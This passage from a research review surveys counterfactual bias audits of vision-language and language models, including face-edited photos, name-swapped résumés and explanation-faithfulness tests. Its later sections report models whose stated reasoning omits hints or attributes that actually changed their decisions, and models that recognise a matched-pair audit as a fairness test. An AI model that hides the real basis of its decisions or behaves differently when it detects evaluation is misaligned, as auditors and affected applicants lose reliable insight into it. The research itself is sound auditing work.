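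An unbiased story is also harder to define than an unbiased choice. Fraser and Kiritchenko point out that telling identical stories for all four people would ignore real differences in experience, but inventing hardship for every Black character would repeat a stereotype.

In *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals*, Howard, Fraser and colleagues (2024) used the *SocialCounterfactuals* pictures to collect over 57 million replies from five open models, plus a smaller number from GPT-4o. An automatic scorer rated each reply's toxicity from 0 to 1. The researchers called the difference between the highest and lowest scores in each set MaxToxicity.

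The average gap was usually low, but gaps were larger in the worst tenth of sets. When asked for five keywords about people whose gender and physical appearance varied, LLaVA-7b had an average gap of 0.21, and a tenth of its sets exceeded 0.42. Some of this is noise, because the models chose words partly at random, so replies to a single picture would also differ. This randomness also produces larger gaps in larger sets. Repeated replies to one unchanged picture would provide a baseline for the noise.

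Noise can't explain which groups' pictures got the most toxic replies. Black people appeared in a sixth of the pictures that varied race and gender but accounted for 40–50% of the most toxic replies in the worst sets. Obese people appeared in a fifth of the pictures that varied body type and gender but accounted for 60–80%. The obesity result may come partly from the scorer, which could rate a plain description such as "fat" as toxic.

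Replies about obese and old people also contained the fewest words related to competence. But when the researchers asked for numerical ratings of job performance or desirability as a candidate, the groups mostly received similar ratings, except for obese people, who were rated lower. An audit that used only ratings would have missed most of the differences in the written replies.

### Ten faces on the same photograph

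Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, started from 48 real photographs, eight each of chief executives, doctors, lawyers, teachers, nurses and cooks. Google's editor Nano Banana Pro made ten versions of each, covering five races and two genders, with instructions to change only the face. The 480 images form a dataset called FOCUS. The researchers used it for three tasks, which they call REFLECT:

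- Choose between two versions of one photograph. The question is who appears to have the higher income, who appears better educated, or whom the model would feel more comfortable asking for directions.
- Pick a salary bracket or level of education for one person.
- Recommend a salary for a job applicant, given a picture and a short biography without names or gendered pronouns.

They tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-VL-Plus, Llama 3.2 90B and DeepSeek-VL2. Not every model appears in every result. DeepSeek-VL2, for example, often gave the same bracket whatever the picture, so its gaps mean little. The main patterns were:

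| Task | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|
| Choice: income | Men ahead | White men often win, Black women often lose |
| Choice: education | Men ahead for GPT-5 and Gemini, mixed for Llama and Qwen | Pattern differs between models |
| Choice: safety | Women ahead | Order varies |
| Bracket: salary | Men ahead | Most groups below White |
| Bracket: education | Women ahead for GPT-5 and Llama, men for Qwen | Less consistent than for salary |
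| Recommended salary | Gaps usually small | Depends on model and occupation |

For an average pair of groups, the models chose the same group about nine times in ten for income and about seven or eight times in ten for safety.

The race gaps in average recommended salary were largest for chief executives, where some models recommended much less for applicants who weren't White. In other occupations the gaps were smaller or reversed. Llama's recommendations differed significantly by race in all six occupations, and Gemini's did for cooks, nurses and teachers. For GPT-5, only one of 18 tests was significant at the 5% level, about what chance would produce. The gaps for chief executives were not significant for GPT-5 or Gemini, so a few extreme salaries may account for them.

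### Why the tasks disagree

GPT-5 tended to choose men as better educated when it compared two versions of a photograph, but rated women as better educated when given one picture at a time. Both tasks used the same faces, so the difference must come from the task.

One likely reason is the wording of the prompts. The comparison prompt instructs the model to approximate how people in society might judge others, even if those judgements reflect stereotypes. The single-picture prompt asks for the person's own salary or education. A model that has learned a stereotype but wouldn't normally apply it could therefore look heavily biased in the comparisons but not on single pictures. Even without a stereotype, a model that has learned that men earn more on average might pick the man for that reason when it has no other relevant information.

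The answer format also affects how large a gap the same small preference produces. Suppose a model estimates that the man in every pair earns $91,000 and the woman $90,000. In a forced choice, it picks the man 100% of the time. If it chooses an income bracket for each person, there is no gap, because both estimates fall in the $80,000–100,000 bracket. If it states its estimates in dollars, the gap is 1.1%.

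*Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji, 2026) shows that a forced choice can add gender assumptions that rarely appear in models' descriptions. The researchers generated pictures of workers whose gender wasn't visible and asked four open models to describe what the person was doing. Three almost never mentioned a gender. When asked to guess "male" or "female", all four guessed "male" for 88–97% of hairdressers, although 92% of US hairdressers are women.

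These pictures aren't matched pairs, so the guesses show a default rather than a response to an edit. In a separate test, the researchers changed the clothes from blue to pink, which substantially weakened the association with men inside a model.

If a single bias score combines such results, opposite results can cancel, as signed score changes do. A model that picks men in 90% of income comparisons and 10% of safety comparisons averages 50%, which looks fair. Absolute values prevent this, but forced-choice results will then usually dominate the score because a forced choice exaggerates small preferences. Separate results for each question are more useful, especially in the format the model will be used with in practice. For example, a company that uses a VLM to suggest salaries learns more from testing its salary suggestions than from testing whom it would ask for directions.

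A score can also go out of date. In hiring tests with text résumés, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 favoured White applicants by 2.12 percentage points, an OpenAI model from 2024 favoured Black applicants by 0.61 points, and one from 2026 showed no gap. The models tested in REFLECT and by Marin-Llobet and colleagues date from 2025 or earlier, so neither audit establishes how current models behave.

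### When the model won't answer

Chen and colleagues ran each comparison twice, reversing the order of the pictures the second time, and kept it only if the model chose the same picture both times. They discarded 19.2% of the comparisons, 87% of them because the model refused to answer and the rest because its answers were inconsistent. They discarded 9% of the comparisons for education, 13% for income and 35% for safety.

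Refusals create a selection problem because models may refuse exactly the questions on which they are most biased. Suppose a model would call 20 of 100 White people and 40 of 100 Black people unsafe, but refuses to answer for 20 of those 40 Black people. Among the remaining answers, the rates are 20% and 25%, so the measured gap is 5 points instead of 20.

An auditor can calculate how much the missing answers could matter. If women win 70% of the remaining safety comparisons, and 35% are missing, their share of all safety comparisons could be between about 46% and 80%. The income results are less uncertain because fewer answers are missing. If men win 90% of the remaining income comparisons, their share of all income comparisons is at least 78%.

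Chen and colleagues found that the share of comparisons kept did not differ between women and men, but it differed between races by about 4% overall and by 11% for safety. Even equal shares don't rule out selection, since a model could refuse different kinds of question for each group. Discarding inconsistent answers has a smaller effect, in one direction. It makes the remaining choices look more decisive, because it removes pairs on which the model has no real preference.

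A difference in refusal rates between groups can itself be unfair, because one group gets less use out of the model. GPT-4o refused 4–6% of requests for keywords about obese people, roughly five times its rate for other body types. Howard and colleagues think such refusals may partly explain GPT-4o's low toxicity scores.

*VISTA* (Liao, Deng and Ren, 2026) found refusal rates between 0 and 65% across six models and five racial groups. Phi-3.5-Vision refused 64.7% of questions about pictures of Asian people, while other models answered those questions normally. The range reflects differences between models as well as between groups, and the generated pictures weren't matched. However, the two models that refused selectively also showed the gaps between groups on real photographs.

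Counting refusals as unbiased answers can hide bias. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) tested this with text alone in *Refusal Is Not Scored*. Llama 3.1 refused 43 of 60 requests about North Koreans with a mental health condition and 20 of 60 about Americans. A word list for detecting bias rated the refusals as clean, so including them made the group that Llama refused more often appear to be treated better. In a second set of requests, the measured refusal rate for North Koreans rose from 1.15 to 1.76 times the rate for Americans after the researchers corrected a filter that missed curly apostrophes in "can't".

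Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting each group's refusal rate alongside the bias in the answers. They would also add a third category for replies that begin with a disclaimer and then answer. The PAIRS score doesn't distinguish refusals from balanced answers, because a model that always refuses and one that chooses each reading half the time both score 0. Fraser and Kiritchenko did report refusals separately, and found similar rates for the groups they compared.

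### Could the edits explain the results?

Because every picture in FOCUS has passed through the same editor, only a trace that depends on the requested face could explain a difference between groups. The researchers ran several checks:

- Location. The average change was more than six times as large inside the face region as outside it.
- Race and gender. GPT-4o recognised the intended race in 97.9% of a sample and the intended gender in all of it.
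- Expression. In 12.1% of the images, the expression differed from the usual one for that photograph. Leaving these out hardly changed the ranking of groups on safety, but changed their win rates by an average of 7 points.
- Mismatched bodies. A woman's face on a man's body might confuse a model. The gender gap in salary brackets was somewhat smaller when face and body matched, but it remained.

They also mirrored the pictures, which shouldn't affect the model's answers. Mirroring changed about 18% of the predicted salary brackets and 9% of the predicted education levels, although the overall differences between groups didn't change significantly. Individual answers are therefore noisy, and a flip rate from this task would need to be well above 18% to be good evidence that an edit had an effect.

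A less reassuring check used a second editor, OpenAI's GPT-5 Image, on 12 photographs and only for the bracket task. Gemini's gender gap had the same direction with both editors in half of the cases, the rate expected by chance. For Qwen's education answers, the direction always agreed. Chen and colleagues call this initial evidence that the patterns don't depend on one editor, but it is better evidence that differences exist than of their direction within an occupation.

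The instructions also let the editor adjust hair where a face would otherwise look implausible. Hair length strongly affects some gender classifiers, so part of a measured gender gap may be a response to hair. The researchers acknowledge that their results apply to this editing procedure and don't isolate race or gender from everything people perceive along with them. They used eight photographs per occupation and don't claim to estimate bias in the wider population of images.

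### Generated people or real photographs

Generated sets are easy to extend, which let *SocialCounterfactuals* cover 260 occupations, compared with six in FOCUS. But the generator draws the whole scene, so its stereotypes can affect the clothes or the room as well as the face.

Azizi and colleagues measured the same effects on generated and real pictures. The extra tendency to select a Black person for crime words had the same direction throughout, but fell from 9.2 points with generated people from *SocialCounterfactuals* to 4.7 with real portraits and 2.6 in ordinary photographs of several people. Another model, SAM 3, selected the Black woman for "the man" 42.9% of the time among generated women and 21.9% among real faces, where chance is 25%. An audit using only generated pictures would have reported a bias that the real portraits don't confirm. The real photographs aren't a perfect standard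 either, because the people in them also differ in clothes, pose and lighting.

Editing real photographs is a compromise between the two. Chen and colleagues compared Gemini's answers on FOCUS with its answers on VisBias, a collection of unedited photographs. They measured how much the answers for women and for men differed from the answers for everyone. These differences were roughly half as large on FOCUS as on VisBias for salary, and at most a fifth as large for education. Clothing and surroundings probably account for some of the larger differences on VisBias, but the two collections also show different people. For education, the differences for Black, Latino and Middle Eastern people were larger on FOCUS, so controlling the scene doesn't always reduce the measured bias.

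Edits to a real scene can also change more than intended. *GeoBiaset* (2026) tests whether a model's guess about where a photograph was taken depends on the person in it. It puts 28 versions of a person into each scene, but the composition and background may vary between versions. Its editing prompt also specifies that the person should be pretty, which may mean something different for each group.

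### What the edited faces represent

Howard and colleagues answer the objection that nobody can change only a person's race by saying that they edit an image, not a person. They still have to decide what a race should look like, which is an ethical problem. Fraser and Kiritchenko acknowledge that a generator asked for a Black woman relies on stereotypical features, and that this narrows the range of people in the test. A model might treat those faces differently but be fair to many Black women who look unlike them, or it might be fair only to the stereotypical faces. Filtering narrows the range further. *SocialCounterfactuals* keeps a set of images only if CLIP can detect the attributes in enough of them, which favours people who look typical of their category.

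Denton and colleagues had refused to edit gender for similar reasons, but without gender edits the income and safety results would go unmeasured. Editing real photographs raises a separate concern, because the people in them may not have agreed to have their pictures altered.

Most of these datasets also allow only two genders. In a small pilot, Chen and colleagues added androgynous faces to 12 of the FOCUS scenes. The salary brackets for men differed clearly from those for androgynous people but not from those for women, so an audit with only men and women would have found no clear gap in those pictures.

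## From edited images to behavioural audits of AI systems

Showing a model the same job applicant with two different faces resembles an experiment that economists ran on employers long before image generators existed. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent 4,870 fictitious résumés in response to newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. Half carried distinctively White names, such as Emily Walsh, and half distinctively African-American names, such as Jamal Jones. Employers called back 9.65% of the first group and 6.45% of the second. British researchers had been running similar tests since at least 1970.

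The résumés sent to each employer differed in more than the name, because two identical applications would probably have made an employer suspicious, so they weren't strictly matched pairs. The researchers assigned the names at random, so the other differences average out over thousands of résumés. This gives an average effect but no flip rate. A language model that keeps no memory between requests is easier to test, because an auditor can send it the same application under two names.

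The names needed checking, just as edited faces do. Bertrand and Mullainathan took candidate names from birth records, asked 30 people in public places about each name, and dropped those, such as Jerome, that were statistically distinctive but that many people didn't associate with a race. They acknowledge that they varied names rather than race itself, and that some employers may not have noticed the racial cue.

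Researchers then applied the idea to text classifiers. In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) describe a classifier that gave "Some people are gay" a 98% probability of being toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. They swapped identity terms in comments and averaged the absolute changes in score. They noticed that some swaps should change the score, such as turning the common insult "That's so gay" into "That's so straight". They therefore focused on comments that people had labelled non-toxic, where they expected fewer such cases.

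Denton and colleagues called their edits of faces the image analogue of this work. Garg and colleagues in turn borrowed from computer vision. One of the remedies they tried was to add altered copies of each comment to the training data, which they describe as a standard technique in that field. Image audits are therefore one of several related kinds of test, and they contribute experience with edits that accidentally change more than intended. Replacing "Emily" with "Lakisha" doesn't carry the same risk, because it can't alter the applicant's work history.

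### Swapping names in job applications to language models

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* applies the résumé experiment to 14 language models released between 2023 and 2026. For each of 6,006 real job advertisements, the researchers wrote four pairs of applicant profiles. The two profiles in a pair were identical except for a Black-sounding or White-sounding name. Each model saw one profile at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. That gives 24,024 pairs per model. These are six of the models, with positive gaps favouring White-sounding names:

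| Model | Released | Share of "yes" answers | Gap in points | Pairs with different answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | +2.12 | 5.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 48% | −0.61 | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 42% | −3.01 | 15.2% |
| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | 13% | −0.16 | 11.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78% | −0.14 | 7.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | −1.60 | 5.9% |

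Of the 13 models released after 2023, seven favoured Black-sounding names by a margin that remained significant after correction for the number of models tested. None significantly favoured White-sounding names. In a similar test of gender on 13 of the models, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, and ten of the other 12 favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. The researchers suggest that changes in how companies train models after the initial training reversed the bias. This is plausible, but GPT-3.5-turbo is the only model from 2023, so only one model represents the period before those changes.

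They also point out that GPT-3.5-turbo's gap exceeds the 1.6 points found in a large field experiment with employers. This comparison is weak because the baseline rates differ so much. Bertrand and Mullainathan's gap of 3.2 points meant 50% more callbacks for White names. GPT-3.5-turbo answered yes for nearly everyone, so its gap meant only about 2% more yes answers for White names, although it rejected Black-sounding names roughly a quarter more often.

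GPT-5.4-mini had almost no signed gap, but the last column shows that it gave different answers to the two applicants more often than GPT-3.5-turbo did. It may have responded to individual names in ways that cancel out across races, or its answers may vary slightly even when nothing changes. The study doesn't include a null edit, such as replacing one White-sounding name with another or sending the same profile twice, which would help separate these explanations.

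### Do the stated reasons match the behaviour?

Language models can also explain their decisions, so an auditor can check the explanation against the effect of an edit. Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023 by adding misleading cues to questions, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. As Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*, the cues shifted the models' answers, but the models didn't mention them in their step-by-step reasoning.

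Young repeated this kind of test on 12 reasoning models, which developers train to write out their reasoning at length before answering. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with hints pointing to a randomly chosen wrong answer. If the model switched to that answer, another language model judged whether the written reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint. The share of switches where it did ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Across types of hint, the share was lowest, at 35.5%, for hints that presented the wrong answer as one the model had given before, and highest, at 79.4%, for hints that presented it as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key.

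These rates depend heavily on the method. A second way of judging the same responses raised the figure for Qwen3.5-27B from 68.3% to 98.9%, moving it from seventh place to first. For DeepSeek-R1, Young reports 74.8%, Chua and Evans (2025) found 59% in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, and the study that Young was following, which worded its hints less explicitly, found 39%. Chua and Evans also found only 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training, so the direction of the difference between the two models is probably more reliable than any single rate.

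Some of the unacknowledged switches may also have happened by chance. When Young moved the wrong answer to first place without adding any text, models switched to it in about 3% of runs. When models were told that they had given that answer before, they switched in about 11% of runs. If 3% is roughly the rate of accidental switching, more than a quarter of the switches among models told this would have happened anyway, and a model can't be faulted for not mentioning a hint that didn't affect its answer.

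In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) combined this test with matched pairs. They had seven models make hiring, loan and university admission decisions. For each task, a language model read 30 of the applications and proposed attributes that might matter. It then wrote two versions of many applications for each attribute. The researchers reported an attribute if it significantly shifted the decisions and the tested model cited it as a reason in at most 30% of the pairs with different decisions.

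One pair of loan applications differed only in a sentence about religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one applicant on the grounds of a high debt-to-income ratio, and approved the other on the grounds that good credit outweighed the same ratio. Someone reading either explanation alone would have had no reason to suspect that religion mattered. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but it cited religion in only 12.4% of the pairs where its decisions differed.

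To check the method, the researchers instructed a model to favour certain attributes and hide this in its reasoning. The method found 85% of these biases. Even in text, it was hard to change one attribute alone, and an automatic check rejected 42% of the proposed attributes because their edits changed other things as well. As with SAIA, the method cannot test for a bias that the language model doesn't propose.

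### Editing out the reason a model gives

*Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (EDCT) takes the attribute from the model's own explanation. It has four stages:

1. Ask a vision-language model a question about a picture, such as "What is the professional's occupation?" When it answers "doctor", ask for the most important visual reason.
2. Have a language model pick out the visual feature that the explanation cites, for instance a stethoscope, and write an instruction for changing it.
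3. Have an image editor carry out the instruction, perhaps by replacing the stethoscope with red headphones.
4. Ask the same question about the edited picture, and request a new explanation. A language model acting as judge gives one point if the new answer fits the edit and another if the new explanation reflects it.

The consistency score for each feature is the product of a point for the answer and a point for the explanation, so it is 1 only if both pass. On 120 pictures with questions, the average score ranged from 0.435 for Llama 3.2 11B to 0.674 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

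The language model used in stages 2 and 4 affected the score more than the editor did. With the same editor, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.674 when Gemini 2.5 Pro was used in those stages and 0.555 when Qwen3-235B was. Changing only the editor moved the score by at most 0.03. The researchers recommend using the more powerful language model. However, a higher score isn't evidence of a better judge, and Gemini 2.5 Pro is from the same family as the model it was judging.

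A low score can mean that the explanation was false, that the model failed to detect the change, or that the edit itself failed. The judge is given the editing instruction but not the picture, so if an edit meant to remove a stethoscope leaves it in place, a model that correctly reports the stethoscope will lose points. One example in the prompt for writing editing instructions breaks the prompt's rule about changing a single element by replacing a firefighter's hose with a cello and also turning the man into a woman.

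The test also has a logical problem, because a true reason needn't be the only one. If the person still wears a white coat, "doctor" remains a sensible answer without the stethoscope. In *EDCT-Bench*, Ding, Vasa and colleagues (2026) revised the test to allow for this. An unchanged answer now passes if the rest of the picture supports it, but the new explanation must not cite the missing feature. They also discard edits that fail an automatic check. On 300 pictures, the best of six models, again Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 0.60. For the first edit to each picture, 71% of its answers and 61% of its explanations were consistent with the edit. Two people agreed on 88 of 100 cases, and the automatic score matched them in 83 of those 88.

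Ding and colleagues stress that passing EDCT doesn't prove an explanation is true. EDCT also can't detect reasons the explanation leaves out, because it edits only what the model cites. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* addresses this by removing an object whether or not the model has mentioned it. It then measures whether explanations are more likely to mention objects whose removal shifts the answer probabilities more. In tests of eight models on about 5,300 image pairs, explanations sometimes omitted an object whose removal had a large effect and mentioned one whose removal had little effect.

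### Controls that carry over to language models

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) used text versions of most of the controls in a good image audit. They gave five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, job applications, loan applications and descriptions of emergency patients. Only the names differed between versions of an application. The models rated each application, accepted or rejected it, or ranked four applications at a time. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a significant difference after correction.

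A null result could also come from a test that is too weak, so the researchers planted differences of known size in the rankings. When they planted a difference of 0.50 standard deviations, they recovered 0.48, but they couldn't distinguish planted differences of 0.10 or less from zero. As a null edit, they ran rankings in which all the names came from the same race and gender. After seeing their first results, they decided to collect 600 new sets of job applicants. With these included, they could rule out a ranking penalty for Black-sounding names larger than 0.052 positions.

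The same study shows how easily other differences can enter a controlled comparison. When the researchers reworded the rating instructions, one version changed the ratings of Black-sounding names by only 0.01 points on a five-point scale, measured on shared applications. Without that restriction, it appeared to lower them by 0.32 points, because the schedule for this smaller test had paired those names with weaker applications. Candidate order also had an effect. Being listed first improved a candidate's ranking by 0.11 positions, which is at least as much as the largest estimated effect of any name group, although the data can't establish which effect was larger.

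### Long tasks, dialects and free text

An image classifier's score depends on one picture, but in a long conversation each reply becomes part of the next input. If changing a name leads an assistant to ask a different first question, the two conversations then differ in more than the name. An auditor can still measure the name's effect on the final outcome, but needs many runs of each version because chance differences also accumulate. Alternatively, the auditor can insert the same earlier messages into both conversations and compare only the next reply. This isolates one step but leaves out whatever the name would have changed earlier. Image editing involves a similar choice between adding only wrinkles to a face and changing everything about the person that ageing would change.

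Some attributes, such as dialect, can't be changed with a local edit. Changing a name means replacing two words, but changing a dialect means altering grammar, vocabulary and spelling throughout the text. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites evidence that models make racially biased decisions based on dialect alone, and that the prose of a résumé can reveal demographic identity even after explicit details are removed. Rewriting a text to change its dialect may also change its tone or the writer's apparent level of education, which is the textual equivalent of leakage.

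Auditing free text also requires a judge to evaluate the output. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) changed the names on résumés and had four models write nearly a million summaries. The facts stayed largely the same, but the evaluative language varied subtly with the name, mostly at the extremes. When a language model made hiring decisions from the summaries, this variation made the decisions unstable in both directions rather than consistently disadvantaging one group. An audit that reported only the average gap could miss this.

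### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises an audit may not behave as it does in ordinary use. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four copies of one application under names associated with different races, then asked in a separate session what the request had been for. The models called it a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time when answering in their own words, and every time when choosing from a list that included that option. They had also ranked all four applicants equal in every such case.

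The equal ranks don't show that the models were hiding a preference. The models also ranked the applicants equal whenever the copies differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, which is a sensible answer for otherwise identical applications. But the models described those sets as bias tests just as often, so the experiment can't separate the effect of recognising a test from the effect of seeing nearly identical text.

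Estimates of recognition also depend on how the question is asked. When the four applications varied in quality, models picked "fairness test" from a list 70% of the time but suggested it themselves only 2% of the time. They picked it 74% of the time even when all the names came from one group, so there was no demographic difference to test.

Showing a model otherwise identical applications side by side seems to reveal that it is being audited. When a model received a single application, its responses never mentioned, unprompted, that the request was a bias test. An auditor can therefore send the two applications in a matched pair as separate requests, which keeps the comparison controlled but hides it from the model. Likewise, a vision-language model that has to choose between two versions of a photograph can detect that only the face differs, but it cannot do so if it sees one version at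 a time.
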